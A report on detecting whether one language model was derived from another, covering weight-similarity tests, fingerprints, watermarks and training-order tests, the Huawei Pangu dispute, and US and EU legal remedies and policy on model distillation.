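Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change any of the network's outputs. But the list of incoming weights changes from (2, 1, −1, 4) to (−1, 4, 2, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.18. In a layer with thousands of units, a random reordering would bring the similarity close to zero.

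Even without a reordering, a raw similarity score doesn't tell the investigator how similar unrelated models would be. Zhu and colleagues get a valid p-value by shuffling the units themselves:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, 99 times in all.
3. Count the shuffled versions that resemble B at least as closely as the real A does. If there are none, the p-value is 1/100.

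This works because random starting weights and ordinary training treat all the units in a layer alike. If A and B are independent, A's real order is no more likely to match B's than any shuffled order is, so the real order has a 1% chance of being the best match out of 100. This holds whatever data the developers used, and A's owner doesn't have to trust anything B's developer says.

A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had tiny p-values. One of the related models started from Llama 2's weights and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also linked Miqu, the Mistral model that a customer's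 employee leaked in 2024, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

If B's developer shuffled B's units before releasing it, these tests would probably miss the connection, though they still wouldn't produce false accusations more often than the p-value allows. A second test handles that case using a language model's gated blocks. A developer who moves one of a gated unit's two weighted sums has to move the other with it. The test pairs up the units of A and B using the first sums, then again using the second. If the models are related, the two pairings agree.

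The second test's p-values have not been proven valid, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. The test still detected a fine-tuned Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original block. None of these tests can show whether B came from A, A came from B, or both came from a third model.

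### Fingerprints that don't depend on the order of the units

Other methods compare properties that don't change when the units are reordered. In the two-unit example, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 3×(2, 1) + 5×(−1, 4) = (1, 23) in either order. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) compares similar products of attention weight matrices. Zhu et al. found other changes to the weights that defeat it, and it can't compare models with different numbers of layers.

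*REEF* (2024) compares what the models compute instead of their weights. It gives both models the same sentences and records the internal representation of each sentence. For each model, this yields a table of how similar every pair of sentences looks to it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then the cosine similarity of the two tables, after an adjustment for their averages:

CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

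Here K and L are the adjusted tables for A and B. Reordering the units changes neither table, and the models can have different widths. But two competent models may both represent two sentences about cats as more alike than a sentence about cats and one about tax law, even if the models have nothing else in common.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025), which introduces the MDIR method, reports that *REEF* gave some pairs of layers similarity scores above 0.9 when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two models with no known connection. The paper also tests several methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins.

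| Method | Correct decisions | Related pairs found when 1% of unrelated pairs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| *REEF* | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

Finding the right parent among many candidates is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested *REEF* on 22 suspect models, using a list of candidates that included close relatives of the true parents. *REEF* ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 and in the top three for 21. It is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but the top-ranked candidate could easily be a close relative of the true parent.

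MDIR mainly uses the embedding table, which gives each token a list of n numbers. It looks for a reordering of A's n dimensions that lines them up with B's, and measures the fit with a score c, which is n for a perfect match. The p-value is roughly

p ≈ n! · exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of all possible orders. For a Qwen model with 896 dimensions, c has to exceed about 102 before the match counts as evidence.

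Zhang and Goldstein discarded that model's embedding table and trained the model with a new tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, so the test did not detect the connection. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and the p-value was about 10^−4750. A rival who replaces the tokenizer can therefore evade this version of the test briefly, but the connection becomes detectable again as the new embeddings adapt to the old layers.

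Adding random noise is no better as a disguise. Adding noise as large as the embeddings to a small Qwen model left c at 99.8% of its maximum, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, from 50.4% to 27.1%.

A p-value of 10^−4750 rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out a mislabelled file or the possibility that both models were derived from a third. MDIR also classifies two models as related if they share only the random seed they started from.

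### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

Comparing B's answers with A's, which an investigator can do without B's weights, often fails to show whether B was derived from A. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token probabilities differed from Llama 2's. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more than the original LLaMA and another independently trained model did.

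Shared data can matter more than shared weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 factual prompts and listed the tokens each model's late layers favoured. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two ten-token lists with five tokens in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

| Relationship | Average score | After correcting for different vocabularies |
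|---|---|---|
| Independent models, identical training data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from the same base model | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Anyone who treated the highest score as proof of copying would accuse the wrong developers. The method was more useful for narrowing down the base models of DeepSeek's distilled students. It ranked the true base first for one of the five students tested and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8.

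Wu and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit version of a model scored 0.92 against the original, and 4-bit versions scored 0.82 to 0.85. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, so the method could confuse a heavily compressed copy with a different model.

### Planting answers that only a descendant should know

An owner can prepare for a dispute by putting a secret in the model before release. In 2024, Xu and others proposed fine-tuning a model on a secret random string. The owner later gives a suspect model the beginning of the string and checks whether the model completes it correctly. The test needs only ordinary queries, so it works on a model behind an API.

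Suppose the owner plants answers to ten secret questions, and an unrelated model would match each one by chance 1% of the time. The probability of five or more matches is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

which is about 0.000000024, or roughly 2 in 100 million. The figure depends on several assumptions:

- **The 1% rate is right.** If unrelated models match 10% of the time, the probability of five or more matches rises to about 1 in 600. The owner should measure the rate on models that can't have come from A.
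- **The matches are independent.** If all ten answers follow one pattern, a model that guesses the pattern may match all of them. In the extreme case, the probability of a false match is 1%.
- **The owner chose the questions in advance.** Somebody who tries thousands of questions on B and keeps the ten that match has shown nothing.
- **The owner tested only one suspect.** Across 10,000 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 4,000.
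- **The answers stayed secret.** If they leak onto the web, a model can learn them without having any of A's weights.

Russinovich and others proposed a scheme called Chain & Hash, which uses cryptography to choose the secret answer to each question. An owner could also deposit the questions with a third party before release.

A failed test is much less informative than a match. If fine-tuning leaves each planted answer with a 50% chance of surviving, a real descendant will produce fewer than five of the ten answers 38% of the time. An owner who can get B's weights should compare those too, because a descendant that has lost its planted answers may still have weights like A's. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fingerprint based on how a model refuses requests, arguing that fingerprints tied to a model's core behaviour should survive more modification.

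*ImF* (2025) points out that the planted answers usually have little to do with the questions, so they look unlike the model's normal behaviour and a rival may be able to notice and remove them. The owner also has to plant them before the rival copies the model, so the method doesn't help an owner who thinks of it after the release.

Rare training data can serve the same purpose by accident. Zhang and Goldstein describe a 2024 dispute over whether Llama3-V had copied MiniCPM. The test was to give the modern equivalents of characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones. Very few models could do this, so correct answers were useful evidence that one model came from the other. However, a third model trained on the same inscriptions would also have passed.

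### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no planted secret. A palimpsest is an erased and overwritten manuscript that still shows traces of the older text. Language models similarly memorise recent training examples better than earlier ones, but keep some trace of both. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so a model that wasn't derived from A should not favour the texts A was trained on last.

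The owner takes a random sample of A's training texts, measures the probability B gives to each, and calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which A saw the texts. If B is independent of A's training run, the true correlation is zero. Subtracting a third, unrelated model's scores from B's removes some of the variation between easy and difficult texts. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

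The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. At a correlation of 0.01, it needs about 315,000 texts to reach a p-value of 1 in 100 million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training records. Some developers had also merged models by averaging their weights. The p-value was 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they had lost much of their ability in becoming harder to detect. The test could still detect an OLMo model from the order of its first pass through the data after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though this required 256 million tokens of queries.

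The same test found an error in the documentation for one Pythia model, which says the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. The test gave a p-value of 10^−60 for the order of the version with duplicates, so somebody had probably mixed up the datasets. Similar errors could mislead any investigation that relies on published descriptions of a model's origin.

The test doesn't require B to return probabilities. It still worked when the researchers estimated them roughly from B's next-token predictions, even with one query per estimate. If the owner can't query B and has only text that B wrote, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive version needs only a few hundred, but the owner has to retrain part of A several times on reshuffled data.

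A low p-value means B depends in some way on A's training run. Fine-tuning is the obvious explanation, but a model trained on a very large amount of A's output might also assign slightly higher probability to the texts A memorized best. The experiments on fine-tuned models don't show how often that happens.

Many owners also won't want to publish what they trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the training order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside expert should ask for proof that the record of that order existed before the dispute, since a dishonest owner could sort the texts by B's probabilities and present the result as A's training order.

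### Marks that pass from teacher to student

When a rival trains B from its own starting weights on A's text, weight comparisons will find nothing. The owner has to look for traces of the text itself, and the usual proposal is a watermark. One common scheme uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of n tokens should contain about γn green tokens. The test measures how far the actual number g is above that:

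z = (g − γn) / √( nγ(1 − γ) )

If half the vocabulary is green, a 1,000-token text with 560 green tokens has a z-score of 3.8. A score that high would occur by chance about once in 13,000 texts. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the tester should count repeated phrases only once.

In 2024, Sander and others showed that a student can pick up a preference for green tokens from a teacher's watermarked text, an effect they called radioactivity. The student's preference is usually much weaker than the teacher's. If 51% of the student's tokens are green, reaching the same z-score takes about 36,000 tokens, which are still cheap to collect from an API.

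The results in the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained students on marked and unmarked versions of the same 1,000 responses, using three marking methods:

- ADFP often left no detectable signal.
- GINSEW separated the marked from the unmarked student most clearly when the attacker expanded a few starting questions into many, but not when the attacker simply imitated responses to a fixed set of prompts.
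- The radioactivity test sometimes gave the student trained on marked text a lower score than the one trained on unmarked text.

The signal could be much stronger in a campaign that collects millions of responses rather than a thousand, because the student would train on far more marked text.

Paraphrasing or translating the responses before training weakened the radioactivity signal, but paraphrasing raised GINSEW's score. ADFP had no signal to remove. Rewriting also has a drawback for the attacker, since it cut the students' similarity to the teacher by more than half on the benchmark's measure.

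A rival may also be able to remove a watermark by training the copy further. Gu and others found in 2024 that a student model can learn to produce watermarked text but tends to lose the watermark when fine-tuned on other data. DuFFin, which tests a suspect model with diagnostic questions and needs no watermark, did no better in the benchmark, where it didn't reliably rank distilled students above unrelated models.

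Even a strong signal shows only that the student was trained on marked text. The student's developer may have collected that text through disguised accounts, bought it from a reseller, or downloaded web pages where other people had posted it. The owner needs evidence about accounts and payments to tell these apart. A different key for each customer would help, since the mark would then show which customer's responses the student had learned from.

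A model calling itself by another model's name, as Kimi K3 did, is even weaker evidence of distillation, because it may have picked up the name from public websites. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often distilled models do this than independent ones, and the difference may be small because so much chatbot text is now online. Unlike a watermark, this test also has no known rate of false alarms.

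### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. A developer can do this by copying a smaller model's feed-forward blocks to make the experts and then training further, a technique called "upcycling".

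The accusation rests on a simple test from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). Yoon, Chun and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, in each of the four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four sequences for each model, with one number per layer. They then correlated Pangu's sequences with Qwen's and got 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

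Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also gave sensible results for models known to be related. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original, and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model kept much of the pattern of the smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it. Pangu's feed-forward weights also resembled Qwen's.

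TMTPost reported that the post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, although the paper lists six names. The post also cited a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other people's open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. That would account for the copyright notice, which is evidence about the code, not the weights. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI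 model plagiarism claims* notes that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained available.

The main weakness of the test is that each sequence has only a few dozen numbers, which often rise or fall smoothly from layer to layer. Smooth sequences can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98. The usual formula for the p-value of a correlation assumes that the points are independent, but values from neighbouring layers aren't. Twelve models are also too few to establish how often unrelated ones reach 0.927, especially since some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

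*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the method on a larger collection of models. The method correctly gave high scores to models that shared a base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. A moderately high score could therefore come from similar architecture and training methods.

The proposed replacement uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer. If the weights average about zero, as they usually do, this value is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. Any improvement probably comes mostly from including the feed-forward matrices, so the new method is not an independent check on the old one.

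The per-layer test found 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench with 1% false alarms, so it is much better than guesswork at answering the question HonestAGI asked. The high correlations in all four attention matrices, together with the similar feed-forward weights, are good grounds for suspecting that Pangu was derived from another model. They aren't proof, because the test doesn't show how likely such a match would be if Huawei had trained Pangu from scratch. In a wider comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein classed Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

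Both sets of weights are public, so independent researchers can apply tests whose p-values are better justified and publish the calculations. Huawei could also release checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If Pangu began with random weights, its earliest checkpoints should resemble Qwen no more than chance would predict.

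## Choosing licences, contracts and legal remedies

An owner can prove that a rival's model was derived from its own and still have no legal claim. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. The owner of a hosted model controls access and can try several kinds of claim, while the owner of an open-weight model has given up that control and has little besides the licence to rely on. This section describes United States law except where noted.

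### Terms of service

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider must show that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. The wording of the terms is rarely the difficulty. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context*, OpenAI's terms prohibit using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions.

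Showing who agreed to the terms is harder. A contract normally binds only the parties to it. If a reseller opened the account and then sold the transcripts to a lab, the provider's contract is with the reseller. Someone who trains on chats that other people posted online may have no contract with the provider. The provider could claim that the lab induced the reseller to break its contract, but would have to prove that the lab knew about the terms and caused the breach. The provider's loss is also hard to calculate, because a distiller with a paid account has paid for every answer.

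Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, adds the problem of pre-emption. Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that would give the owner more control over copying than copyright does. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp.'s claims against Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts from X, partly on this ground. A model provider could argue that it sells its own service and doesn't merely host other people's posts. Guan says U.S. law has largely not addressed distillation, so neither side can be confident of winning.

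A provider can stop serving a customer without going to court. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools shortly before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit reverse engineering and using the models to develop competing products.

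OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it hadn't restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't say whether OpenAI would qualify. No court had to decide whether comparing two models amounts to developing a competing product, or how much loss the alleged breach had caused. Suspension is therefore quick, but it leaves the provider to decide whether its own terms were broken.

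Suspension worked because OpenAI was using accounts that Anthropic could identify. A lab that goes through resellers loses one account and opens another.

### Trade secrets

A trade-secret claim has more demanding conditions. The owner must show that the information was secret, that it was valuable because it was secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant got it by improper means. Theft of a weights file fits these conditions well, but distillation fits them less well because the distiller never gets the file.

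Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that a model's ordinary answers can hardly be secret when anyone with an account can get them. Mondaq presents the theory that favours owners, in which the secret is everything the model has learned. On this view, the provider sells answers but has chosen not to release that learning, and the distiller extracts it anyway.

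Under the federal trade secret statute, reverse engineering is not an improper means of getting a secret, and Guan thinks this exception badly weakens the claim. But the statute counts misrepresentation as improper, so a lab that used false identities has a weaker defence than one that bought answers openly.

The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. The defendants had scraped life insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. A federal appeals court allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed because the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to compete with its owner. Sokhansanj calls this the outer limit of the trade-secret argument, since the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Collecting a language model's answers doesn't produce a copy of its weights the way collecting enough quotes produces a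 copy of a price list.

A trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning is much more promising than one over ordinary answers, provided the owner can prove that the defendant got the reasoning. A provider that encrypts its reasoning traces can point to the encryption as a specific step it took to keep them secret. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover reasoning that three providers had concealed. Sokhansanj had written a month earlier that there was no evidence that distillers could get complete hidden reasoning, but accepted that the case would be different if they could. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

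European law has a similar gap. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. A provider in Europe may therefore need contract terms that restrict reverse engineering before it can make a good trade-secret claim.

### Copyright

To win a copyright claim, the owner has to show that it owns a protected work and that the defendant copied protected parts of it. Neither a model's weights nor its answers easily meet these requirements.

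A distiller trains different weights to produce similar behaviour, without copying the original weights or software. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea or method. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering for this reason.

A distiller copies the model's answers, but U.S. copyright requires a human author. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* describes a January 2025 report in which the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for copyright in the output. The office also rejected the argument that Congress should change the law to counter international competition, including from foreign companies that distill American models. If an answer contains protected text that a customer supplied, the claim would normally belong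 to whoever wrote that text.

*From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) likewise finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Patents look no more useful, because, as Sokhansanj points out, distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented implementation, and the leading labs haven't claimed it does.

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Victims can also sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

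Breaking the terms of service generally isn't enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A lab that has a valid account and trains on the model's answers is in much the same position.

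Getting around a ban is different. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook wrote telling it to stop. A provider that suspects a particular lab should send it written notice withdrawing permission, as well as closing the account. If the lab then returns under a false name, the provider can argue that the lab knew it had no right to use the service.

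Sokhansanj prefers this legal route because it targets deception, not distillation itself. But the provider still has to identify the people behind the new accounts, and would struggle to collect damages from a company with few American assets.

| What happened | Best legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named customer trains a competing model on answers | Contract, starting with suspension | Proving the training and the loss |
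| A banned lab returns under false names | CFAA and contract | Proving who used the accounts |
| A lab gets around protections on hidden reasoning | Trade secrets, possibly the CFAA | Proving that the lab got the actual reasoning |
| A lab buys transcripts from a reseller | Inducing breach of contract | The lab never agreed to the terms |
| A developer trains on publicly posted chats | Probably none | No contract and no bypassed barrier |
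| An employee copies the weights | Trade secrets and criminal law | Recovering every copy |

### What an open-weight licence can control

Someone who downloads a model's weights can get answers from them without deceiving anyone. The owner can only set conditions, and it isn't clear how far courts would enforce them. A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, normally under copyright. But in a summary of American law, Guan writes that model weights usually don't count as original works. If so, the licence might bind only people who accepted it as a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party could argue that they never did.

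The best-known licences also differ a great deal in what they ask for:

| Licence | Changing the weights | Training another model on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) | Permits it, with conditions | Forbids it for other language models, except models derived from Llama |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Permits it; a published model's name must begin with "Llama" | Permits it, with the same naming rule |
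| Gemma terms (February 2024) | Permits it; developers must pass on Google's use restrictions | Treats a model trained to perform like Gemma as a derivative |
| DeepSeek-R1, MIT licence (January 2025) | Permits it; copies must keep the copyright notice | No restriction |
| gpt-oss, Apache 2.0 (August 2025) | Permits it; developers must keep notices and mark changed files | No restriction |
| Kimi K2, modified MIT licence (July 2025) | Permits it; very large products must display the model's name | No separate rule |
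| Kimi K3 licence (July 2026) | Large businesses that host models need Moonshot's agreement for commercial use | Those businesses need the same agreement |

Meta's Llama 2 licence barred developers from using Llama to write training data for, say, a Qwen model. In July 2024, Meta allowed this under the Llama 3.1 licence, but required the new model's name to start with "Llama". Llama 3.3's licence has the same rule. DeepSeek built its largest student model on Llama 3.3 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which includes "Llama" but not at the start.

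Gemma's terms take a different approach, which also appears in a licence on Hugging Face titled *MODEL LICENSE*. Under that licence, distilled models are derivatives, including those trained on synthetic data, but "Outputs by themselves are not deemed Model Derivatives". Suppose Alice runs such a model and posts 10,000 of its answers online, and Bob trains a model on them. Bob's model may be a derivative even though the answers aren't, but Bob never downloaded the weights or accepted the licence. The owner would have trouble enforcing the licence against Bob, for the same reason that a hosted provider has trouble with purchased transcripts.

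Kimi's terms have become stricter. The K2 licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2. Moonshot AI described this clause as its "only modification" to the MIT licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence. The K3 licence requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to have a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. That averages about $1.7 million a month, a twelfth of K2's revenue threshold.

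K3's licence defines such a business as one that lets others use or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that only have a model built into particular features. The agreement must be in place before K3 is used for "any commercial purpose", so a large hosting company would need one even to use K3 only to write training data for a commercial model.

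An owner choosing a licence should first decide what it wants to control. If it wants credit, a naming rule is easy to follow and fairly easy to check. If it wants a share of hosting revenue, a rule like K3's targets a small number of visible companies. A ban on training with outputs is the hardest to enforce, because the owner doesn't see the queries and may find no trace of the outputs in the finished model. An owner that can't tolerate distillation therefore shouldn't publish the weights.

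### The same training under different permissions

Suppose Moonshot collects a million answers from GPT-5 through accounts opened under false names, and another million from gpt-oss-20b running on its own chips. It could train on both sets in the same way, but collecting the first would probably breach OpenAI's terms and might violate the CFAA, while the Apache licence allows the second.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list both models among those Moonshot distilled, without distinguishing between them. But the agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate technique, and they base their claim that the companies violated terms of use on how those companies gained access to the models. They don't explain how Moonshot used gpt-oss-20b. If Moonshot used another company's hosted copy, that company's terms might have applied, but nothing in the advisory suggests a breach.

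An American company has also trained a model on data from a Chinese one. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Inkling*, says the company began post-training (the stage after general pretraining) with synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". That step used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning.

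The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the model, released in January 2026, under the modified MIT licence. On the published facts, Thinking Machines did nothing this kind of licence forbids. The naming clause would matter only if Inkling counted as a derivative work of Kimi and a product using Inkling passed one of the size thresholds. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0, so other developers can train on Inkling's answers in turn.

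The result might have been different under the K3 licence, which Moonshot published twelve days after Inkling came out. Thinking Machines sells access to fine-tuning through its Tinker service, which looks like a Model as a Service business. If its revenue had exceeded $20 million in 12 months, it would have needed Moonshot's agreement to use K3 in the same way.

Thinking Machines disclosed more voluntarily than it did under disclosure rules. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), completed for the EU market, uses a form that asks developers to specify which models generated their synthetic data, if those models are on the market. The company answered only that it had used internal and third-party models, so the document doesn't reveal that Kimi was involved.

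Another American product depended on Kimi more directly. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* mentions that Cursor, which makes programming tools, based a coding model on Kimi K2.5. A model built from Kimi's weights is a much clearer case of a derivative work than one trained partly on Kimi's answers.

### Government action as of December 2026

The United States has no law specifically against distillation. Reuters wrote that distillation "is not illegal" in a November report carried by Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The government measures in force are general laws, official warnings and controls on chips.

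The White House's April memorandum was the first warning. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* identifies it as NSTM-4 and describes it as a step towards a government response. The September advisory recommends defences to American companies but places no new legal duties on the accused companies.

Distillers could face penalties under two older statutes. The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act provides for sanctions against foreigners involved in significant trade-secret theft. Both require that the distiller took a trade secret, which is the weakest argument when the distiller collected only ordinary answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepted a similar limit in July, when he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property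 theft.

American companies generally need a licence to export technology to a company on the Entity List. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not listed any company over distillation as of October. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, but Anthropic and the agencies still accuse it of distilling American models. Listing restricts what a company can legally buy but doesn't stop it from using a reseller that hides its identity.

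The new export rule that took effect on November 19 covers certain data centers outside China that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA reports that, under guidance from December 1, some operators already providing these services must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, whether or not their developers use distillation.

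The most important proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on April 15, 2026. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and make the companies on it eligible for the Entity List and for blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and bar Americans from most dealings with the target. The bill's official title limits its purpose to "closed-source, American-owned" models, so distilling the open-weight gpt-oss would apparently fall outside it.

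The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records a 43 to 0 committee vote for the bill, but no vote by the full House or the Senate. In mid-November, supporters were still calling on Congress to pass it.

In late October, two House members introduced another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which has not become law. According to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026), it would give NIST, the federal standards agency, 180 days after enactment to define "AI distillation attacks" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report that recommends, among other measures, imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

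China has responded mostly with statements. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

In September, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The talks would be part of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to start. Inkling supports the ministry's claim that American companies distill Chinese models, but one use of Kimi for a small fraction of training is weak evidence that they do so "extensively".

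So far, providers' technical defences seem to have had more effect than any law aimed at distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed source who said better safeguards had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. It also says safeguards slowed Moonshot, which has denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards would affect some labs sooner because those labs mainly use distilled data to refine existing models, while limits on computing power would do more to slow the training of new flagships.

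### The dispute over policy

The economic argument for protection is that a company won't spend billions of dollars on a model if a competitor can get much of the benefit for a small fraction of the cost. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's February letter to Congress, in which the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. Supporters of H.R. 8283 say that export controls are less effective if a Chinese lab can replace expensive training with answers from American models.

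Critics reply that learning from competitors is normal and often useful. Sokhansanj argues that a new property right in outputs would let AI companies control text they didn't write and would concentrate power in a few of them. The companies have themselves benefited from published research and open-source software. Small developers would probably suffer most from a broad rule, since they can't afford to create all their own training data. China's Commerce Ministry said that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to ban their access to Chinese open models, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*, a Romanian news report.

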